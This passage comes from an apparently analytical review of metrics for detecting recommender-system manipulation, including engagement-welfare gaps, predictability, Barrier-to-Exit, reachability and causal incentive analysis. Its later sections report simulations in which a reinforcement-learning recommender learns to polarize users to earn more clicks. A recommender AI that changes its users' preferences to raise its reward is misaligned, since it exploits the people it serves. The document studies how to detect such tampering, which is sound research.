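A follow-up comparison gives a similar result. Zhu and colleagues trained each recommender on data they describe as purely greedy, then measured where it placed the user's favourite and least favourite of five results. (They give the share of greedy data as zero, which elsewhere in the paper means the opposite.) DeepFM put the favourite at position 2.56 on average and the least favourite at 3.47. SetRank put them at 2.999 and 2.996, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that it manipulates more. However, a random order would also put both at position 3 on average. SetRank may have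 learned a pattern that averages out to the middle, but it could produce the same figures by ignoring the user's preferences. Scoring the same pages in random order would be an easy check, but the published results don't include it.

The training data mattered here, as it did in Mirror's sequential experiments. As the greedy share of that data rose, every recommender got more clicks and a lower favourite ratio. SetRank can imitate greedy pages because its input includes which results appear together. DeepFM can't represent such combinations, but it can still learn some of the same behaviour, because greedy pages put less-favoured results in positions where they attract clicks, and a model that scores items one at a time will probably attribute those clicks to the items themselves.

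### How the score rewards half a manipulation

Mirror's definition of manipulation requires both a change in preferences and a gain for the platform, but the score adds the two parts, so either one is enough to raise it. Suppose the unbiased ranking has a favourite ratio of 0.8, and a badly trained recommender has a ratio of 0.6 and gets no more clicks than that ranking. The first term is 0.2/1.4 = 0.143, the second is 0, and the score is exp(0.143) = 1.15. The score would still be 1.15 if clicks fell by half.

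Zhu and colleagues' score ranks LambdaFM as the most manipulative of the three learned recommenders, although SetRank gets more clicks and more of those clicks are on favourites. They note this contrast and remark that not every departure from users' preferences is an effective manipulation. Taking the smaller of the two terms instead of their sum would fix this, since the result is 0 unless both conditions hold. Calculated from the averages in the table, the smaller term is 0.012 for DeepFM, 0.013 for LambdaFM, 0.018 for SetRank and 0.085 for the greedy ranking.

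The reported scores are also higher than these averages imply. Putting DeepFM's average CTR and FCTR into the formula gives 1.07, but its reported score is 1.12, probably because Zhu and colleagues scored each page separately and then averaged the scores. Since neither term can be negative, good pages can't offset bad ones, so random error raises the average score. For example, if the unbiased ratio is 0.8 and a recommender achieves 0.9 on one page and 0.7 on another, its average ratio is also 0.8, but its average score is 1.03.

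Correcting the formula would not remove every false positive, because FCTR measures the share of clicks that go to favourites. For example, a user might click ten items on a page of 50, eight of them favourites. If a new order leads the user to notice four more interesting items without missing any of the old ones, clicks rise to 14, the favourite ratio drops to 0.57, and the score is 1.40, which is worse than the greedy ranking's. Both terms are positive, so taking the smaller one would flag this recommender too, even though the user has lost nothing and found more to read.

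### Users who would rather have stopped

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop Mirror's assumption that behaviour reveals preferences. Their user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 is thoughtful, but it can decide whether to leave only when the current item doesn't appeal to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, so welfare is the value system 2 gets from the session.

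Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, which the paper calls moreishness.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that, system 1 may keep the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items, and each of them costs W. Adding the phases gives

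Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 can foresee all this. If welfare would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all, and both quantities are 0. With W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | v | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
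| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Drawn out and less valuable | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

All three changes lengthen the average session from two items to five, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. One change more than doubles welfare, and the other two reduce it. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions keep growing until they reach six items at p = 0.8, where welfare reaches 0. Beyond that point the user quits completely, much as a heavy user might suddenly delete an account.

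Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. System 1, the user's impulsive side, plays no part in that case, so engagement and welfare can diverge even for a user with perfect self-control.

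Moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose v rises with p, from 3 at p = 0 to nearly 4 as p approaches 1, because fun content is often more tempting and more enjoyable. With q = 0.5, welfare peaks at 4.17 when p = 0.29, compared with 4 when p = 0. A platform that eliminated all temptation would therefore leave this user slightly worse off.

None of this requires manipulation. The platform in the model tries to make its users happy but goes wrong because it treats engagement as a sign of happiness. The user's preferences never change, so every preference distance is 0, but a gap metric would still flag the platform.

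### Evidence about welfare that a platform can collect

A real platform has no welfare function to read values from, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several other sources of evidence.

A survey after each session can show whether longer sessions are better. For the moreish content in the table, average welfare is 2.0 in sessions of one item and 2.2 in sessions of two or three. It then declines and is negative from nine items onwards. For the content that stays interesting, every item adds another 2. If satisfaction rises and then falls with session length, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down.

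Platforms can also ask people how long they wanted to stay. In the moreish case, the user wanted two items and consumed five, so three were unwanted. The number of unwanted items depends only on p, which makes it a useful measure of temptation. But a platform shouldn't simply minimise it, because it is 0 for anyone who has quit and 0.41 at the best level of moreishness in the previous example.

Even without a survey, a count of visitors reveals departures that average session length among visitors hides. With v = 3, q = 0.5 and no moreishness, anyone whose alternative is worth less than 3 per item will visit. When moreishness rises to p = 0.75, the limit drops to 1.2. People with better alternatives leave first, and those who remain have longer sessions.

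Finally, a platform can suggest a break, which gives users kept there only by system 1 a chance to leave, while those still interested will carry on. If many users leave at that point, the content was moreish.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

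Overall, readers slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. Readers judged the algorithm's political tweets to be much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and these tweets also made them angrier. Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that the engagement-based ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. Milli and colleagues conclude that this ranking serves users' engagement better than their stated preferences, especially in politics.

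The evidence for a gap is good for political tweets but weak for Twitter as a whole, where engagement and stated preference moved in the same direction. A simulation that averaged welfare across all topics could miss a similar gap. The engagement and stated-preference results also come from different experiments, because the audit didn't measure engagement.

Past recommendations also affect the chronological timeline used as the baseline, because people tend to follow accounts they come across in their feeds. The audit measured preferences at only one moment, so although it can show that the ranking chose tweets people didn't want, it can't show that the ranking changed their preferences.

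Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest, out of roughly twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The small pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents, since the algorithm had picked half of it for engagement. Still, the result suggests that what people say they want is an imperfect measure of welfare, particularly for anyone who thinks people benefit from hearing the other side.

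### When a reply is an objection

The size of the gap also depends on which kind of engagement the recommender learns from. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024. Each participant stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model identified which values the posts in their feed expressed.

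The researchers compared the ranking of values in people's answers with the ranking in their feeds, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.302. The correlation for the values that X's algorithm amplified within those posts was −0.150, so the algorithm tended to promote posts that fitted people's values less well.

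The correlation varied by type of response. Among Democrats, it was 0.408 for reposts, 0.254 for likes and −0.070 for replies. Among Republicans, it was 0.284, 0.222 and 0.056. Many people apparently reply to posts because they disagree with them. In documentation that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a recommender built this way could treat an angry objection as strong evidence that the user wants more such posts. Epstein and colleagues caution that they haven't tested this mechanism causally. The figures for individual engagement also rest on only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

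Content can conflict with a user's values without reducing their welfare. For example, someone who cares about nature may want to read about a politician who doesn't.

### Temptation, mistakes and poor ranking

Suppose a news app introduces a new recommender. Its users go from 10 clicks a day to 13, while the number of articles they say were worth reading falls from 8 to 6. Any gap metric would register this, but the change could have several causes.

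The new ranking might be worse, so that people have to open more articles before they find what they came for. People might misjudge which articles to open because the recommender favours headlines that oversell them. The recommender might wrongly count furious replies as approval. People might also give in to temptation and read one more piece of celebrity gossip after they had meant to stop. Or the recommender might be manipulating them, for instance by alarming them about crime because worried readers check the news more often.

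Some of these explanations lead to different predictions. If poor ranking is to blame, a model that predicts preferences more accurately should narrow the gap. Better summaries should help if people are misjudging articles, and giving replies less weight should help if the recommender misinterprets replies. If the problem is temptation, many readers should leave when the app suggests a break. A simulation can test each prediction by changing one part and rerunning with the same users.

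These tests are worse at separating temptation from manipulation, because the two can overlap. A recommender that learned to show gossip when a reader's self-control was weakest would exploit a weakness in how that person decides. This is close to Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, even though the reader's preferences stay the same. Kleinberg and colleagues' platform, by contrast, raises moreishness by accident while trying to please people. Session lengths and welfare could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about how the recommender chose what to show.

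Manipulation can also leave no gap between what users click and what they say they value. After three rounds of the long-horizon policy, the user in the running example would tell a survey that they wanted to see more politics. Clicks and stated satisfaction would both have risen, so a metric that compared them would not flag the policy. Scoring the clicks under counterfactual preferences would detect the manipulation. FCTR would too, because it uses the user's initial favourites as the standard, but for the same reason it would also flag the delighted jazz listener.

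## Predictability of users and their freedom to change course

Manipulation that raises both clicks and stated satisfaction may still be detectable, because it may make users' choices easier to predict. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that a system rewarded for clicks benefits when users become more predictable.

### Russell's argument

In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell thinks an algorithm designed to maximise clicks can do better than simply showing people items they like to click on: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The system can then show these users items they are likely to click on, which brings in more revenue. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes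 the passage and calls the claim bold and surprising. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes another line from the book, in which Russell writes that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to maximise its reward.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) describes a commercial version of the argument, which Shoshana Zuboff calls the prediction imperative. Companies secure revenue by better predicting what their customers will do, and as competition increases, shaping behaviour becomes the most reliable way to predict it.

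A small example shows how predictability alone can increase clicks. Each day a reader is in the mood for either politics or sport. The system shows one article, and the reader clicks only if it matches the mood. If the moods are equally common, a policy that has to guess gets a click at most half the time. If the reader comes to want politics nine days in ten, a policy that always shows politics gets a click 90 per cent of the time. Clicks have risen by 80 per cent, even though the reader is no keener on news than before. The circular world simulated by Carroll and colleagues contains a similar incentive, since its users choose less randomly near 270°.

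A recommender might also promote extreme content simply because it gets more clicks immediately. A measure of predictability can show whether users changed as Russell expects, but not whether the recommender gained from the change.

### Entropy and accuracy

One measure of predictability is the entropy of the user's next choice, which uses the same formula as the entropy of consumption but applies it to the probabilities of everything the user might do. The lower the entropy, the more predictable the user. The other common measure is a predictor's accuracy, the share of choices it gets right. The best possible predictor always names the likeliest outcome, so its accuracy equals the largest of the probabilities. For a single item that the user either clicks or ignores, the two measures give:

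| Click probability | Entropy (bits) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

A policy that raises the click probability from 0.40 to 0.75 makes the user more predictable, in line with Russell's argument. But a user who clicks only 10 per cent of the time is even more predictable and produces few clicks. Both measures give this user the same score as one who clicks 90 per cent of the time. They can also move in the wrong direction, because a policy that raises the click probability from 0.10 to 0.40 quadruples its clicks but makes the user harder to predict.

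The same thing happens in the cooking, travel and politics example. Under the long-horizon policy, a click on the slate of cooking and politics becomes more likely with every round, but the entropy of the choice goes from an initial 1.41 bits to 1.47, 1.20 and 0.76 after rounds one, two and three. It rises at first because the user's interest in politics catches up with their interest in cooking before exceeding it. An analyst who stopped after one round would conclude that the user had become less predictable, although the policy was already steering them.

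### A better predictor or a changed user

Suppose a platform's model predicts 60 per cent of users' choices correctly in January and 75 per cent in December. Either the model has improved or the users have changed, and testing each month's model on both months' users helps to show which. The percentages below are invented to show three possible patterns.

| What happened | January model, January users | December model, January users | January model, December users | December model, December users |
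|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved | 60 | 75 | 60 | 75 |
| Users kept their favourites but chose them more consistently | 60 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Users acquired new favourites | 60 | 45 | 40 | 75 |

The last pattern is ambiguous. Each model does badly on the other month's users because it learned different tastes. December's users may be easier to predict, or December's model may have a better design that would have reached 75 per cent in January too. To find out, the analyst can train January's design from scratch on as much December data as it originally had from January. If it now gets 75 per cent right, the users have become easier to predict, but if it still gets 60 per cent, the improvement came from the design of December's model.

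Both groups of users must also be shown the same slates. In the running example, the user's choice has an entropy of 1.47 bits on a slate of cooking and travel but 0.84 bits on a slate with cooking alone, even though the user hasn't changed. A recommender that learned to surround one obvious favourite with unappealing items would therefore seem to have made its users more predictable. The test should also use choices that neither model saw in training, since December's model may have memorised what people did in January.

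This is easier in a simulation, where the experimenter can save the users' state in January, restore it later and draw new choices. The experimenter can also read the choice probabilities directly and compute their entropy without a predictor. If a predictor's accuracy rises while entropy on the same slates stays constant, the users' choices have not become less random.

### Users who become predictable by themselves

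Even if users have changed, the recommender may not have caused it. Someone new to wine might choose equally among eight grape varieties, which gives an entropy of 3 bits. A year later they have learned that they like Riesling, so they buy it half the time and divide the rest of their purchases equally among the other seven, which lowers the entropy to 2.4 bits.

Growing expertise can also lower prediction accuracy, because accuracy depends on what the model can represent as well as on the person. An experienced opera listener may choose recordings by conductor, and a model that includes only the composer will predict those choices less accurately than the choices of a beginner who plays the famous arias.

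A random recommender can serve as a baseline, as it does for preference shifts. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, interest in some items keeps rising or falling even under random recommendation. The probability of a click on those items approaches 0 or 1, so the entropy of each click approaches 0 without any steering. Subtracting the change under a random recommender would remove this effect. As with preference shifts, though, the comparison would penalize a good recommender that helped the wine drinker discover Riesling sooner.

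The main difference between the wine drinker and someone trapped in a profile is that the wine drinker can change course. If they tired of Riesling, they could start buying something else, and a good recommender would soon adjust. Several metrics try to measure this freedom directly.

### Barrier-to-Exit

Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, propose Barrier-to-Exit as a proxy for the effort a user must make before a system recognises that their preferences have changed. Its inputs are a user's dated ratings and a score for how relevant each item is to each category, such as "violence" or "animation" for films. The calculation has three steps:

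1. For each period, compute the user's revealed preference for a category, c = Σ m·r, where r is the rating of an item and m is the item's relevance to the category.
2. Set an upper and a lower threshold at two standard deviations above and below the mean of recent values of c, and average these thresholds across categories.
3. Find a period when c was above the upper threshold and a later one when it was below the lower threshold. The barrier is the sum of c over the periods in between.

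Suppose the thresholds stay at 18 and 5, and a user's preference for violent films runs 20, 12, 10, 11, 3. The barrier is 12 + 10 + 11 = 33. (Rakova and Chowdhury's published formula also includes the two end periods.) A user who kept rating violent films for longer before dropping them would have a higher barrier.

Rakova and Chowdhury illustrate the metric with one user of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They had no record of what the site recommended to this user, and they acknowledge that a full analysis would require playing out counterfactual worlds. This is a serious gap, because a person who gradually loses interest in violent films will have a high barrier even without a recommender.

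The formula for revealed preference is also odd because every rating, even a bad one, raises the result. Five one-star ratings count as much as one five-star rating, so a user who protests against the violent films in the feed by rating them all at one star appears to like violent films.

Rystrøm applied the metric to a commercial dataset of about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The data had no relevance scores, so he estimated them from how often categories occurred together. He modelled the logarithm of the barrier, controlling for user, category, and the number of ratings the user made during the period. The barrier grew by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over twenty years. He found the trend highly significant but wrote that it fell short of a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

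That caution seems right. By the model's estimate, doubling the number of ratings raises the barrier by about 53 per cent, more than the whole twenty-year trend. Adjusting for this number is necessary because busy reviewers automatically get higher barriers, but it may remove part of the effect being studied. If a recommender makes it harder to leave a category, people will probably rate more books on their way out. With the number of ratings fixed, the barrier can grow only if the average rating or relevance grows, so more generous reviewers could account for some of the trend. Amazon's recommender also relies largely on purchases and browsing, which the dataset doesn't contain.

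Another problem, which more data wouldn't solve, is that the metric can be calculated only for users who have crossed both thresholds, about 51,000 of the roughly 15 million in Rystrøm's dataset. A user who never manages to leave a category has no barrier value. Neither does one who goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one in consecutive periods, because there is nothing in between to add up. The metric therefore omits both the users who never leave and those who leave immediately. If a recommender became so restrictive that the users who found it hardest to leave stopped leaving, the average barrier could fall.

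### Which items a user could reach

Reachability avoids this selection problem because it doesn't wait for anyone to leave. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, call an item reachable for a user if some permitted change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it. The inputs are the trained recommender, the user's history, and a rule for which ratings the user may change. For each user and item, the analyst solves

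minimise cost(new ratings, old ratings), subject to the system recommending the item

If no set of ratings satisfies the condition, the user can't reach the item. Otherwise, the difficulty of reaching it is the smallest change the user would have to make from their existing or predicted ratings. A user's recourse is the percentage of unseen items they can reach. An item is available if at least one user can reach it.

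Dean and colleagues study matrix factorization, which represents each user and each item as a vector and predicts a rating from their dot product. In this model, an item can be unreachable purely because of where its vector lies. Suppose film C's vector is halfway between those of films A and B. Its predicted rating is always the average of theirs, so it can never be higher than both. A system that recommends only the top film will never pick C, whatever the user does. In general, leaving aside ties and adjustments for each film's average rating, such a system can recommend a film only if the film's vector is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the films' vectors.

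Dean and colleagues tested models of different sizes on 10 million MovieLens ratings of 10,681 films. With 16 dimensions per vector, about 60 per cent of films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 dimensions, about 99 per cent were. Unavailable films tended to be less popular. The test gives a lower bound on availability, because it checks whether a user whose vector matched the film's would be recommended the film, and a film that fails might still be reachable by a user with a different vector. Dean and colleagues nevertheless take the first figure to mean that the small model makes only about 60 per cent of films available.

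Large models offered the most recourse to users who could edit long rating histories, but smaller models offered more to users who could only react to five new films. Recourse was slightly greater when those five were chosen at random than when they were the films with the highest predicted ratings, so someone who follows the feed closely has a little less power to redirect it.

Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extend the idea to recommenders that choose partly at random. Maximum reachability is the highest probability of a recommendation that the user can bring about:

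ρ*(u, i) = max over permitted actions a of P(system recommends item i to user u after a)

Lift is reachability divided by the item's probability when the user takes no strategic action. If an item has a probability of 0.001 by default and the user can raise it to 0.02, the lift is 20. A recommender that picks uniformly from 1,000 items gives every item a reachability of 0.001 and a lift of 1, since nothing the user does changes the probabilities. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) found that randomness increased users' agency as measured by reachability. Curmei and colleagues also found higher average reachability with more randomness, but higher lift with less. Lift seems closer to what people mean by control, though it can mislead when the default probability is tiny. Raising a probability from one in a billion to one in a million gives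 a lift of 1,000, but the user is still very unlikely to see the item.

Curmei and colleagues also compared matrix factorization with a nearest-neighbour model, which scores each film by the user's ratings of similar films. Users of the nearest-neighbour model had less lift on average. Rating the films next in line for recommendation was ineffective because those films resemble one another, so the ratings affect only the scores of similar films. Users of this model who want recommendations unlike their past ones would do better to edit their past ratings than to rate the films in their feed.

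Increasing reachability doesn't have to make a model less accurate. Suppose a model places films A, B and C at 1, −1 and 0 on a line, so that C never gets the highest predicted rating. Adding a second coordinate can give every film a vector of length 1, with A at (1, 0), B at (−1, 0) and C at (0, 1). Current users get a second coordinate of 0, so their predicted ratings stay the same. But a user whose new ratings raise their second coordinate enough can reach C. Curmei and colleagues prove that this construction works for any matrix-factorization model if users can rate a sufficiently varied set of items and ratings can take any value.

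The weakness of reachability is that it assumes users know how the model works and plan their ratings perfectly. To get a film recommended, a user might have to give low ratings to films they love. Users cannot get an unreachable item through the permitted actions, but they may also never find the actions that would get them a reachable one. Curmei and colleagues therefore describe reachability as necessary but not sufficient, and Dean and colleagues warn that an audit could lend "an appearance of fairness without substance" if its cost function is unrealistic.

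### Two simulated users with opposite intentions

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, replace the perfect strategist with a user who simply tries to explore. They use a large language model to play 200 users, with tastes summarised from real histories, and run the simulation twice. In one run the prompt tells the users to watch some items outside their tastes, and in the other it tells them to rely heavily on the recommendations. Each run lasts eight rounds, and the recommender retrains after every round. The metric, Bubble Escape Potential, is

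BEP = average over rounds of (Σ D for exploring users / Σ D for passive users)

Here D is the number of distinct categories among the items the system recommends to a user in that round. D measures consumption diversity, and comparing the two runs is meant to isolate how much a user's effort changes it. A low value for this comparison indicates that trying to escape makes little difference.

On MovieLens data, random recommendation scored 1.35 and TiCoSeRec, a model that uses the order of a person's past choices, scored 1.24. More accurate models generally had lower scores, which Feng and colleagues call a dilemma between accuracy and filter bubbles.

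However, the score for random recommendation is hard to reconcile with what the metric is supposed to measure. A random recommender ignores what its users do, so explorers and passive users should get equally varied lists, and the score should be 1. The most likely explanation is that explorers saw more items. The simulation shows recommendations page by page, and the experimenters set explorers' activity to the highest level and passive users' activity to the lowest. Users who view more pages will see more categories. Counting the same number of items for everyone would remove this effect. Without that correction, the score reflects both how the recommender responds to users and how many pages they view.

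The ratio also doesn't measure how much variety people see. A recommender that shows passive users 2 categories and explorers 3 scores 1.5. One that shows passive users 10 and explorers 12 scores 1.2, so it appears to trap its users more, although its passive users see over three times as many categories as the first recommender's explorers.

This may explain a result that Feng and colleagues find counter-intuitive. When they replaced part of each recommendation list with random items, the score fell slightly until about 30 per cent of the list was random, then returned to its original level near 70 per cent. They conclude that mild randomness does not help people escape. But if explorers see 6 categories and passive users see 5, random items that add 2 categories to each list lower the score from 1.20 (6/5) to 1.14 (8/7), even though both groups see more categories.

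### Blocked exits and users who never try to leave

Suppose a user loses interest in cooking and wants astronomy, but the recommender keeps showing only cooking whatever the user does. The chance of a click on a cooking item falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after, so a measure of predictability does not change. Barrier-to-Exit does not detect the problem either, because it is calculated from ratings rather than from the contents of the feed. Once the user stops rating cooking videos, the metric may record a successful exit even though the feed still shows only cooking.

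Reachability detects this system, since no action brings up astronomy. Bubble Escape Potential should detect it too, if both groups see the same number of items. A simulation could also test it more directly by switching a user's main interest at a chosen round and counting the rounds until the feed resembles that of someone who had the new interest all along. This would come closer to the effort Rakova and Chowdhury wanted to measure. It would also give a result for every user, including those whose feed never catches up.

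None of these tests can detect a recommender that keeps users where they are by preventing them from wanting to leave. The myopic policy in the running example does this by accident. It would start showing politics as soon as the user's interest in politics exceeded their interest in travel, but the user never sees any politics and so never develops that interest. Switching the user's interest by hand, or telling a simulated user to explore, gives the user the desire to leave that the policy keeps from forming. Detecting this kind of lock-in requires comparing the user with a counterfactual baseline, such as the same user under the coin-toss recommender.

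## Tests of whether the recommender profits from changing its users

The metrics so far describe what happens to users, so they can't show whether the recommender changed people by accident or because the change brought in more clicks. To find out, researchers examine the policy. They check whether the recommender could gain from changing users, whether it learns to do so in training, and whether its policy would be different if users couldn't change.

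### The path from a recommendation to later clicks

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Square nodes are decisions, diamonds are rewards, and circles are everything else that matters, such as the user's opinions. An arrow from opinions to clicks means opinions affect clicks. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker can observe.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive over a variable if influencing the variable is a way to change the system's reward. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the reward. In its recommender example, the choice of posts influences the user's opinions, which influence clicks, so the incentive can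 exist. The recommender has no such incentive over the opinions the user started with because it cannot affect them, even though its reward might have been higher if they had been different.

Whether a particular system has the incentive depends on the numbers as well as the arrows. The definition requires that, for every optimal policy,

E[reward, with X as it would have been under decision d] ≠ E[reward]

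for some alternative decision d. Suppose the recommender in the running example must pick one slate for all three rounds. Its best choice is cooking and politics, which earns 2.543 clicks. Now keep that slate on the screen, but let the user's interest in politics develop as if the slate had been cooking and travel, so that it stays at 0. The expected clicks fall to 3 × 0.788 = 2.364. The difference of 0.18 is what the slate earns by changing the user. (It beats cooking and travel by only 0.10 because, without the change, it would be 0.08 behind.)

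Everitt and colleagues note that the diagram alone doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and that the definition excludes side effects, meaning changes to the user that don't affect the reward.

The result also depends on which nodes the modeller includes in the diagram. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the photographs. The recommender's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A diagram that contains only recorded clicks therefore omits a cause of later clicks.

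Kasirzadeh and Evans add a node for the user's preferences, which creates a path from each recommendation through later preferences to later reward. Without that node, every path to the reward runs through recorded clicks, which the designers want the recommender to influence, so the diagram shows no problem. Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that it is often unclear which nodes to use, since a person's preferences, their beliefs and the AI system are hard to separate cleanly.

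Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to change users by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The recommender then gets no reward for changing the user, but it is still rewarded for showing posts the model expects the user to like. The prediction must leave out any effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that companies commonly train click predictors on past user data. Those data, and therefore the predictions, depend on how people react to recommendations, so the recommender may still adapt to how people can be influenced. Kasirzadeh and Evans also object that a user who becomes interested in politics independently would keep getting a feed based on an outdated model.

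### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions that separate an opportunity from its use. User tampering is learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences. This requires a path in the diagram and also some influence along that path that would raise the expected reward. A recommender exploits user tampering if

π(s) ≠ π′(s) for at least one state s

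Here π is the policy that the recommender learned, and π′ is the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. A state is what the recommender has recorded so far, such as the articles shown and clicked. Comparing π with π′ is called the severed-link comparison because the training that produces π′ removes the causal link from recommendations to preferences.

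The long-horizon policy in the running example exploits user tampering, because it would not open with politics if the user's interests couldn't change.

### Thirty political articles

Kasirzadeh and Evans's 30-round experiment with left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles has five simulated users, who begin with these click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
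|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each article that a left-wing or right-wing user sees from the opposing side multiplies their probability of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. They capped the probabilities at 0.75 because it seemed unrealistic for users to click on everything from their own side.

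Tampering can increase total clicks even if it polarizes the user only slightly. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks, because the chance of a click is 0.1 instead of 0.4. If 20 left-wing articles are still to come, the recommender gains clicks overall as long as the chance of a click on each rises from 0.4 to more than 0.415.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. They chose the basic version over the neural-network version common in industry because it provably converges towards the best policy. A neural network might have converged on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward. After training, they ran the policy for 10,000 sessions with each user and recorded how often it chose each source at each step.

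The learned policy went through the phases described earlier, first profiling left-wing and right-wing users, then polarizing them, and then satisfying the stronger preferences it had created. The same phases appeared with four users not used in training, including an "extremely left" user who clicks on left-wing articles half the time. Because these users follow the same polarization rule, the result shows that the strategy carries over to new starting preferences but leaves open whether it would work on people who respond differently to opposing views.

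The centrist is a useful control because the polarization rule applies only to left-wing and right-wing users. The policy mostly showed this user centrist articles, which is consistent with it polarizing the others to get more clicks later. But the centrist also has different initial tastes from the other users, so a strong-left user with fixed preferences would be a better control.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude one that chooses sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever has the best click rate so far. The two policies earned similar reward, so reward alone would not have revealed the tampering. They find this concerning because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy even though a policy not designed to polarize anyone did about as well.

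This doesn't show that polarization added almost nothing to the recommender's reward. Ten random choices include about three articles from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarizes its users and then benefits from it. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the policy may polarize users by chance, but they don't estimate how much of its reward comes from doing so.

In a simpler example, reward alone can fail to distinguish a helpful policy from an addictive one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts an earlier recommender model by Evans and Kasirzadeh. The recommender knows whether the user prefers comedy or drama, and it can show either what the user prefers or addictive content. The user watches in both cases, so both policies earn the maximum reward. If addictive content doesn't tempt the user, the helpful policy still earns the maximum,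 but the addictive policy earns nothing.

### What the severed-link comparison would add

Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploitation by comparison with a policy trained without the link, but they report no such policy. Instead, they infer exploitation from how often the learned policy chose each source. The inference is fairly convincing, because the policy spends much of the second quarter showing a left-wing user articles they rarely click on, which is hard to explain otherwise.

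The missing comparison, with a policy trained on users with fixed preferences, could still change the estimate of how much tampering occurred. That policy would also need to infer each user's preferences, and it might make some unpopular recommendations early in the session to do so. The comparison would show how many of the right-wing articles were there to polarize the user.

One could also run the existing policy on users with frozen preferences, which requires no retraining. A policy that always showed left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average from a strong-left user with fixed preferences. Showing right-wing articles for seven rounds instead would lose about two of those clicks. A large loss would suggest that the policy relies on users changing.

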